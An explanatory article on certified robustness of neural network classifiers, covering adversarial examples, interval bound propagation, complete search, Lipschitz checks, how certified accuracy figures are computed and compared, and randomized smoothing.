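# Misreading certified robustness results for neural networks

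## What is a robustness certificate, and how is one computed?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Most of these networks are classifiers, which learn from examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Papers on certified robustness usually summarize their results with one percentage, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. Readers often mistake this percentage for a measure of how hard the network is to fool, which is a broader property.

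### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. It computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. In 2013 Battista Biggio and coworkers, and independently Christian Szegedy and coworkers, showed that a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can change the output. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial that Biggio co-wrote, that the change can be too faint to see or hear. Finding such a change takes little computation, yet random noise of the same size rarely has the same effect. Speech recognisers are also vulnerable. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe a recording that people hear as a question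 about the time but a speech recogniser transcribes as an order to cancel a meeting.

Attackers usually find such inputs with the same calculus used to train the network. They compute how each score changes with each input value, then shift all the values in the direction that most lowers the correct answer's score relative to the others. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this in many small steps and moves the input back within the allowed distance whenever a step takes it too far.

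Researchers responded with defences, which they mostly tested against the attacks known at the time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace one sequence of attacks and defences. Defenders countered the first one-step attacks by training networks on adversarial examples, and attackers moved to attacks with several steps. Defenders then tried defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of another, and attackers broke that too. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, recall that Carlini and Wagner beat several published defences in 2017 by writing a new attack objective for each one. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner beat defences that had worked only by obscuring the gradients that attacks follow.

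One defence that has held up well against many attacks is the stronger form of adversarial training, which searches for the worst nearby input at every training step. But a failed attack proves little, because the attack may just have been weak. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used PGD to attack a small network's classification of a handwritten eight. They ran it for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search over the same set of allowed changes then found an image that the network classified as a two.

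Certificates were meant to end this situation. A proof that no nearby input changes the answer covers every attack within that neighbourhood, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues, who defend this line of research, describe certification as a way out of the cat-and-mouse game.

### Distance, ball and threat model

A proof about "nearby" inputs requires a definition of "nearby". The field uses Lp norms, which measure the size of a change. Suppose an attacker changes three values of an image by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 and leaves the rest alone. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.5. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, which is 0.3. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.2.

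The perturbation ball of an input is the set of all inputs within a distance r of it, and r is the radius. The ball is round in L2, a diamond in L1, and a box in L-infinity, where each value may move by up to r independently of the others. The same radius therefore means different things in different norms. For example, an L-infinity radius of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels of an MNIST image of a handwritten digit to change by 0.1 at once, and that change has a Euclidean (L2) length of 2.8.

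The ball is also part of a threat model, which is security researchers' term for a description of what an attacker can change, know and want. In the usual threat model for certificates, the attacker alters the input when the network is used, can choose any point in the ball, and wants the network to return a different class. The attacker may know everything about the network, because the proof covers every point in the ball. This threat model does not cover attackers who tamper with the training data or steal the model.

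### The definition

Write F(x) for the class that the network predicts on input x. The network is locally robust at x with radius r if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, F(x′) = F(x),

where the double bars stand for whichever norm the author has chosen. This is, up to notation, the definition that Mangal and colleagues use, and the rest of the field uses close variants. It is a statement about one input x. It compares the network's answers with one another, and the true class of x appears nowhere in it.

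The definition is easier to calculate with when restated in terms of margins. The margin over a competing class is the predicted class's score minus that competitor's score. If every margin stays positive throughout the ball, the predicted class doesn't change. To certify x, it is therefore enough to find a positive lower bound on the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. The deterministic methods below differ mainly in how they compute this bound and how far it falls below the true minimum.

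Two words describe how far one can trust a certifier, meaning any procedure that issues certificates. A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input that is robust. When a complete certifier refuses an input, it can produce a counterexample: a point in the ball where the class changes. Soundness by itself is cheap. A program that refuses everything is perfectly sound, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a certifier vacuous. (Most soundness proofs also treat the network as exact mathematics and leave out the rounding that computers do.)

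An incomplete certifier can fail to certify an input either because the input is not robust or because the method is too crude to prove that it is, so an uncertified input may still be robust. Brau and colleagues make a related point that heavy training may make a network hard to fool while leaving no practical way to prove it. A simple linear classifier, by contrast, always permits an exact certificate, though the certified radius may be tiny.

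### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to bound the margin is to pass the whole ball through the network as a box. Gowal and colleagues describe the procedure for L-infinity balls. It replaces each input value x with the interval from x − r to x + r, then computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's value.

Most networks alternate two kinds of operation. The first is a weighted sum, z = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. If the incoming box has midpoint m and half-width h, the outgoing box has midpoint Wm + b and half-width |W|h, where |W| is W with its minus signs dropped. Dropping the signs accounts for the worst case, in which each input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum furthest. The second operation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers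 into zero. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of the incoming interval gives the two ends of the outgoing interval.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound slightly at the last layer by writing the margin directly as a weighted sum of the last hidden units, so that terms the two classes' scores share cancel before any bounding. Bounding the scores separately and subtracting the worse ends would count those shared terms twice. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

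A toy network shows how this works and how it goes wrong. It has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The network chooses between two classes, and the margin of the predicted class over the other is 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.05. At this input, both hidden units equal 0.2, so the margin is 0.25. The intervals for two L-infinity radii are as follows.

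| Quantity | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.38 to 0.42 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h₁ and h₂, each | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Lower bound on the margin | 2(0.16) − 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.13 | 2(0) − 0.4 + 0.05 = −0.35 |
| True smallest margin | 0.21 | 0.05 |

At radius 0.02 the bound is positive, so the method certifies the input. At radius 0.1 the bound is −0.35, so the method does not certify it, even though the network gives the same answer for every input. The two hidden units are always equal, so the margin is h₁ + 0.05, which is never below 0.05. Interval propagation misses this because it records a range for each unit and discards the relations between units. The bound of −0.35 would require h₁ to be 0 and h₂ to be 0.4 for the same input, which is impossible. Here the bound is 0.25 − 6r for radii up to 0.1,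 so certification fails from a radius of about 0.042 onwards.

In a deep network, the slack from one layer widens the intervals in the next. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much incomplete methods like this can underestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, using small digit classifiers on which they could also compute that distance exactly. They compared several methods, most of them tighter than plain intervals, but in L-infinity the best certified distance was still less than half the true one.

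There are two ways to recover some of the loss, and the first is to change the network. Gowal and colleagues put the interval bound into the training objective, so that the network was trained both to classify correctly and to have a good worst-case bound. They raised the radius slowly from zero because training at the full radius from the start was unstable. Networks trained this way adapt until the crude bound becomes fairly tight, which surprised people who had expected to need more elaborate bounds. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the share of test digits that were misclassified or lacked a certificate fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. However, this also means that a network can be easy to certify because it was trained for the certifier.

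The other way is to keep more information by using linear bound propagation, a family of methods that includes CROWN. These methods bound each unit by linear expressions in the inputs instead of by two numbers. In the toy network at radius 0.1, both hidden units are then x₁ − x₂, so the subtraction cancels and the bound is exactly 0.05, which certifies the input. However, if a ReLU is on at some points in the ball and off at others, the linear expressions become approximate too.

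### Complete search

A complete certifier searches for a counterexample without approximating, and it will find one if one exists. A ReLU has only two states: when it is on, its output equals its input, and when it is off, its output is zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and its smallest margin is easy to compute exactly. The certifier must then account for all the combinations of states.

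Tjeng and colleagues do this with mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They first use cheap bounds to show that the input z of a given ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0 the unit is always on, if u is at most 0 it is always off, and in both cases it needs no further thought. Otherwise the unit is unstable. They then add a switch a that can only be 0 or 1, and they require of the output y that

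y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be zero, and when a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The L-infinity ball adds two linear constraints per input value, and a last condition requires some other class to score higher than the correct one. The solver looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. Any values it finds give an adversarial example, and a proof that none exist is the certificate.

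The toy network at radius 0.15 is the smallest example in which this search has cases to check. There, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, and both hidden units are unstable. If both are on, x₁ − x₂ is at least zero and the margin is at least 0.05. If both are off, the margin is exactly 0.05. One can be on and the other off only where x₁ = x₂, and the margin there is also 0.05. The search therefore certifies the input, whereas interval propagation at the same radius would give a lower bound of −0.45 and fail to certify it.

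Each unstable unit has two cases, so n of them give 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a naive search would face 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The paper also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so in practice no algorithm should be expected to be fast on every network. Its tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can hold together. It starts by allowing the ReLU conditions to be violated, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repair fails.

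Search time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The first, trained with a certifier in mind, had about 121 possibly unstable units per test image, and a query took 3.5 seconds on average. The second, trained on adversarial examples, had about 546, and a query took 136 seconds. For the first network, the solver settled every test image at L-infinity radius 0.1. It found a misclassified input in the ball for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust. PGD had found such inputs for 4.11% of the images, so it missed only a few of the vulnerable ones.

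The leading tools today combine the fast methods with the exhaustive one in a scheme called branch and bound. They first compute a linear bound for the whole ball. If the bound is inconclusive, they split one unstable ReLU into its two cases, compute tighter bounds for each, and repeat until they have proved every branch or found a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes per query. The same queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

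Complete certifiers still time out on harder cases. For the same competition, one of the organisers ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on six recent image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, which is about 5% overall and 14.33% for the worst network. Sixty of the queries were used in the competition, including 36 chosen because they had taken more than 100 seconds or had never finished. The winner settled 63.3% of the sixty, a figure that understates how well the tools perform because the selection favoured hard queries. A complete certifier with a time limit is in practice incomplete, and an input on which it timed out may or may not be robust.

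### The Lipschitz check

The third method does no search and follows no box through the layers. It relies on a single number that limits how fast the margin can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L times d. Suppose a margin has constant L and currently stands at m. Within a radius r it can fall by at most L·r, so it stays positive as long as

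m > L·r.

If this holds for every competing class, the input is certified. Murray uses the check in this form. Dividing m by L gives the largest radius that the check can certify, so one can compute a radius for each input instead of fixing it beforehand. If L is known only for the whole list of scores and not for each margin, the certified radius in L2 is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L. This is a special case of a theorem that Brau and colleagues state for all Lp norms. The scores come from a single run of the network, so once L is known, this method takes far less computation than the other two.

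L is hard to find. Almost every ordinary network has a Lipschitz constant (attention layers, the core of transformer models, are the exception), and the easy way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the layers. In L2, the constant of a weighted sum is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU has constant 1. The product is always a valid upper bound, but it is often much too high because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

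The toy network has the same problem. Its first layer has spectral norm 2, and the weights 2 and −1 in the margin have length √5, so the product is about 4.47. The true constant of the margin is √2, about 1.41. With a margin of 0.25 at the input, the product certifies an L2 radius of about 0.056, and the true constant would certify 0.177. The network's answer never changes, so both radii are far too small. Even the exact constant is the margin's steepest slope anywhere, and the check assumes that the margin falls at that slope all the way.

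For these reasons, most work in this area builds networks to suit the check. Designers restrict every layer to a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1, and then train for large margins. They often use orthogonal weight tables, which preserve the length of every vector exactly and so keep the product close to the network's true constant. Keeping the tables orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that these networks stayed modest in size. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to update the tables with less computation, replaced the usual image filters with simple shifts of the data, and trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Size alone therefore no longer rules out a deterministic certificate, provided the network is designed for it from the start. The check usually gives very small radii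 for existing networks that were trained without certification in mind.

A fourth method, randomized smoothing, takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Because the method is statistical, each certificate has a small stated probability of being wrong.

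## What does a certified accuracy figure count?

A certifier judges one input at a time. To get a figure for a whole network, researchers run the certifier on a test set whose true classes they know, and count. Call the test inputs x₁ to xₙ and their true classes y₁ to yₙ. Let C(xᵢ) be 1 if the certifier proves that the network F is robust at xᵢ, for a chosen norm and radius, and 0 if it does not. Then

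certified accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs for which F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1.

Mangal and colleagues use the same formula, up to notation, and call the result verified robust accuracy. Other papers call it "certified robust accuracy" or report its complement, certified error. An input must meet both conditions to count, because a network can give the same wrong class throughout a ball. Some definitions seem to leave out the first condition. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, define certified accuracy as the share of inputs that are certifiably robust. This gives the same count, because they call a network robust at an input only if it gives the true class throughout the ball.

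Papers usually report two other percentages alongside certified accuracy. Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. It equals robust accuracy at radius zero. Empirical robust accuracy uses attacks instead of a certificate. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a stated set of attacks finds no misclassified point in the ball. The usual set is AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks, two of which are variants of PGD.

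What readers usually want to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly, whether or not anyone can prove it. For most networks nobody can compute this number, but the other figures enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The first inequality holds if the certifier is sound. The second holds because an attack that finds a misclassified point shows that the network is not robust there.

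### A worked example

Suppose a network classifies 780 of 1,000 test images correctly. At some stated norm and radius, attacks fail on 680 of those 780. The certifier certifies 620 images, 600 of which the network classifies correctly. Every image then belongs to one of five groups.

| Network's answer | Result at the stated radius | Images | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Certified | 600 | The answer stays correct throughout the ball |
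| Correct | Not certified, and the attacks failed | 80 | The network may or may not be robust here |
| Correct | An attack succeeded | 100 | The network is not robust here |
| Wrong | Certified | 20 | The same wrong answer throughout the ball |
| Wrong | Not certified | 200 | The answer was wrong before any attack |

Clean accuracy is 78%, empirical robust accuracy is 68% and certified accuracy is 60%. The true robust accuracy on these images lies between 60% and 68%, depending on how many of the 80 undecided images the network classifies robustly. A stronger attack could lower the 68%, and a better certifier could raise the 60%, without any change to the network.

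The certified accuracy is 60%. It is easily confused with the share of images that have a certificate, which is 62% and includes 20 wrong answers. Of the 400 images outside the 60%, the network got 220 wrong without any attacker, attacks broke 100, and the other 80 were neither certified nor broken. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to conclude that an attacker can break the remaining 40%.

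### Uncertified is not the same as broken

The undecided group can be tiny. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares two certifiers on a network trained for certification, using the same 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At L-infinity radius 1/255, α,β-CROWN gives a certified accuracy of 49% and the paper's own certifier gives 50%, while 51% of the images are still classified correctly under PGD. The true robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 50% and 51%. At radius 2/255 all three figures are 39.5%, so the true value is known exactly.

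Adversarial training often produces networks with high empirical robust accuracy but almost no certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples at L-infinity radius 2/255. It classified 88.67% of the test images correctly when they were clean and 72.41% under AutoAttack. They list its certified accuracy as roughly zero because their certifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence, since a certifier that could handle a quarter of all images would still fail on ten random ones about once in 18 tries. But De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a similar test on 500 images and got 1.2% for a network with an empirical robust accuracy of 73.26%. These figures establish only that the true robust accuracy of such a network is between about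 1% and 73%.

This makes it hard to say which of two networks is more robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained certifiable networks to imitate adversarially trained ones of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the imitator has a certified accuracy of 65.08% and an empirical robust accuracy of 68.39%. The original's figures are about zero and 72.41%. The imitator ranks higher on certified accuracy and the original on empirical robust accuracy, so either could be more robust. On MNIST at radius 0.3, however, the imitator's certified accuracy of 93.98% is higher than the original's empirical robust accuracy of 93.83%, so the imitator must be more robust on this test set, though perhaps by only 0.15 percentage points.

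Certified accuracy also depends on the certifier and its time limit. Mao and colleagues point out that papers often compare their results with figures copied from earlier papers, which used different certifiers and time limits. They add that the older methods were poorly tuned. When they retrained and re-certified the main methods under equal conditions, the lead of MTL-IBP, a 2024 method, over plain interval training on MNIST at L-infinity radius 0.3 fell from 0.52 percentage points to 0.10, or ten images in the test set.

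### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

So far the counts concern only the images in the test set. Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that extends the figure to inputs nobody has tested. Let D be the distribution from which natural inputs come, and let F*(x) be the true class of x. The certified accuracy over D is the probability that the network classifies a random input from D correctly and the certifier certifies it at radius r. Now let an attacker take each input x and add a change δ, chosen in any way at all, as long as its norm is at most r. The theorem states that, under the conditions below,

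accuracy of F on the attacked inputs x + δ ≥ certified accuracy of F over D.

The proof takes three steps. The network is right about an attacked input if its answer, F(x + δ), matches the true class, F*(x + δ). If the true class is constant within the ball, F*(x + δ) equals F*(x), so one can compare the network's answer with the class of the original input. Whatever δ the attacker picks, it can do no more harm than the worst change in the ball. If the network classifies x correctly and x has a certificate, even that change leaves the answer at F*(x). The attacked accuracy is therefore at least the probability of drawing such an x.

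The proof relies on the following conditions:

- The attacker starts from inputs drawn from D. If a network has been tested on photographs of clear roads and then meets fog, the theorem no longer applies, even with no attacker present.
- The true class does not change within distance r of any natural input. Where it does change, a network that keeps its answer is making a mistake, and the certificate only proves that it makes it reliably.
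- Natural inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. If two of them were closer than that, their balls would overlap, and an input in the overlap would need two true classes at once.

Mangal and colleagues regard these as mild assumptions and cite evidence that standard datasets are separated in this way. The conditions are harder to meet at larger radii, which require more separation. Empirical robust accuracy has no matching theorem. It measures accuracy under the attacks that someone ran, and a new attack can lower it.

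The theorem is about the certified accuracy over D, which a test set only estimates. Mangal and colleagues bound the estimation error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples. For n independent test inputs, the chance that the measured figure exceeds the true one by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images, 3.9 for 1,000 and 8.7 for 200. In the worked example, the measured 60% supports a lower bound of about 56% for new inputs, with 95% confidence.

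The calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample and that nobody used them to choose the network. The first assumption can fail badly when researchers save time by certifying only the start of a test set. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's training method gave an average certified accuracy of 14.12% on the test set. One of the networks behind that average had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images. A random sample of 500 would rarely produce a gap that large.

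### Certification in training, in evaluation and in use

Mangal and colleagues also note that "certification" means different things at three stages of a network's life.

Certified training means putting a certifier's bound, or something close to one, into the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues did with intervals. This produces no certificates, so a network described as "certifiably trained" has no guarantee until a sound certifier has checked it. The most successful current methods for L-infinity do not even train on a valid bound. They mix interval bounds with adversarial examples, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting estimate of the worst case is unsound.

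To evaluate a network, researchers run a certifier on a test set and report certified accuracy. Speed matters less at this stage, and taking minutes per image can be acceptable.

A deployed system can run the certifier on each input as it arrives. If the check passes, the system gives the network's answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer or calls in a person. When an input passes, the network gives the same class to everything within distance r, including the original input if an attacker within the threat model has altered it. Mangal and colleagues argue that only Lipschitz checks are fast enough to run on each input in this way; Murray's takes milliseconds. A failed check guarantees nothing, and an attacker can exploit that by altering inputs so that the system keeps refusing them.

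Each certificate in a certified accuracy evaluation covers only the ball around one test image, and a new photograph will almost never lie in any of those balls. A certified accuracy of 60% means that the network should be both correct and certifiable on about 60% of new inputs from the same source. To find out whether a particular input is certifiable, someone has to run the certifier on it, and even then a certificate doesn't show that the network's answer is correct.

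Certified accuracy is measured with each ball centred on a clean image, but in use the ball is centred on the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have moved. Suppose a clean image passes the check at radius r and the attacker moves it by r. The answer stays the same, but the ball around the new position reaches as far as 2r from the clean image, so the check may now fail. To guarantee a pass after the attack, the clean image has to pass at radius 2r. With a Lipschitz check that is enough, because the margin starts above 2Lr and the attacker can remove at most Lr.

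The largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at L2 radius 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that radius. If a system using this network always answers, it is guaranteed to answer correctly on at least 81.7% of the test images when an attacker is limited to radius 36/255. If the system instead refuses every input that fails the check at 36/255, the guarantee against the same attacker falls to 68.6%.

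### The best current figures

The table gives leading results for deterministic certificates, which have no stated probability of error. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so an L-infinity radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two steps.

| Test set | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
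| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 | 93.98% | 98.85% | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 65.08% | 79.21% | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 40.39% | 54.84% | SortNet, as listed by Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | L-infinity, 1/255 | 14.12% | 28.62% | CC-Dist (De Palma) |
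| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) |

AD-CERT and CC-Dist train an ordinary ReLU network with interval bounds and have it imitate an adversarially trained one, then check the result with a branch-and-bound certifier. SortNet and LipNeXt are networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. SortNet is the oldest method in the table, but at 8/255 it is still well ahead of AD-CERT's 35.84%. De Palma notes that networks like SortNet improve further with artificially generated training images, which these L-infinity comparisons leave out.

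LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 result does use generated images. Without them, its best certified accuracy at 36/255 is 73.2%. BRONet, a 2025 design, has the best earlier results that Hu and colleagues list at this radius, with 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet, both using generated images.

Progress on MNIST has slowed. The 2018 result of Gowal and colleagues at radius 0.3 corresponds to a certified accuracy of 91.95%, and the figure has risen by about two percentage points in the eight years since. Certified accuracy on colour photographs has much more room to improve, and training for certification greatly reduces clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues report that the seven-layer network used for AD-CERT reaches 91.27% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training. With AD-CERT, its clean accuracy drops to 79.21% for radius 2/255 and to 53.69% for 8/255.

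The best certified accuracy is also far below the best empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. For CIFAR-10 at L-infinity radius 8/255, Brau and colleagues put the best empirical figure at about 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The best certified accuracy in the table at that radius is 40.39%. The two figures come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy of either one.

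### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table does not rank the networks, even within one test set. Of the two MNIST networks, one has 93.98% certified accuracy at radius 0.3 and the other has 98.53% at radius 0.1. A certificate at radius 0.3 also covers radius 0.1, so the first network has at least 93.98% at 0.1, which could be higher or lower than the second network's 98.53%. The table also doesn't show how the second network would do at 0.3.

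The ranking of two networks by certified accuracy can reverse when the radius changes. Hu and colleagues show this by comparing their CIFAR-10 networks, trained without generated images, with AOL, a 2022 design, at several L2 radii.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
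| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is 9.2 points ahead of AOL, but at 108/255 it is 5.7 points behind. The ranking of the two LipNeXt networks also reverses between 36/255 and 72/255. Which network is "more robust" therefore depends on how large a change the attacker can make, and if a paper reports only one radius, readers see the ranking only for changes up to that size.

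Results in different norms are even harder to compare, because the balls have different shapes. The L2 ball of radius 36/255 allows a single colour value to change by 36 steps. The L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 doesn't, but it allows every value in the image to change by two steps, which the L2 ball does not. Neither ball contains the other, so 81.7% in one and 65.08% in the other measure robustness to different sets of changes. Equal radii can mislead for the same reason. Murray certifies an MNIST network at radius 0.3 in L2, while the usual MNIST benchmark at 0.3 is in L-infinity and covers a far larger ball.

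The clean accuracy must also come from the same network as the certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii in the table, so the clean accuracy of 57.0% and the 22.4% certified at radius 1 come from different networks.

Some summaries give too little information for any comparison. In the abstract of *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report 78% certified accuracy on MNIST and "94% certification at small perturbations" on CIFAR-10, but give no norm or radius for either. It is also unclear from the word "certification" whether the 94% includes images that are certified but misclassified.

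## What does a certificate from randomized smoothing promise?

The certifiers described so far analyse the network itself, and they work best on networks designed or trained for them. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, so it works with a classifier of any size or design. Lecuyer and coworkers first used it to certify an ImageNet classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the radius formula that most later work uses.

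### From votes to a radius

The method starts with a base network f and a noise level σ (sigma). Gaussian noise adds to each input value an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when the input carries this noise. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

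1. Run f on a few noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on many new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate. Using new copies keeps the guess in step 1 from biasing the count.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability. The standard formula for this (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives a bound that is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
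4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the L2 radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share p into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies. Suppose σ is 0.25 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate. The lower bound p is then 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and the radius is about 0.32.

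The formula works because moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes the move can change. Cohen and colleagues prove that the top class loses the most votes when the base network has a flat boundary between two classes, at right angles to the move. In that case, the top class's vote share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the example, a move of 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to 68% at worst, and a move of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the other class can tie.

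No method could certify a larger ball from the vote share alone. But real networks are rarely the worst case consistent with that vote share, so the smoothed classifier is often robust beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere but has a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

Step 4 also assumes that one other class gets all the remaining votes. The full formula is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an input even when the top class has less than half the votes. If p is 0.45, q is 0.05 and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.19, whereas the four-step procedure would abstain. Other kinds of noise give certificates in other norms, and researchers have adapted randomized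 smoothing to text.

### The ceiling set by sampling

The number of copies, n, limits the radius even when all of them vote for the same class. The lower bound on that class's probability is then α^(1/n), because a class with exactly that probability would win all n votes with probability α. With α at 0.001, the largest possible radii are as follows.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
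|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would require about 24 million noisy copies, all given the same label. Because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified, curves of certified accuracy against radius drop abruptly to zero at that ceiling. A smoothed classifier with σ at 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 0% at radius 1, however robust it is, so the 0% does not show whether an attack would succeed there.

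### The certificate covers the vote

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. If a system certifies inputs with smoothing but then answers with a single run of f, an attacker can fool it inside the certified radius. To keep the guarantee, the system has to answer every input by taking a vote over f's outputs on noisy copies of that input.

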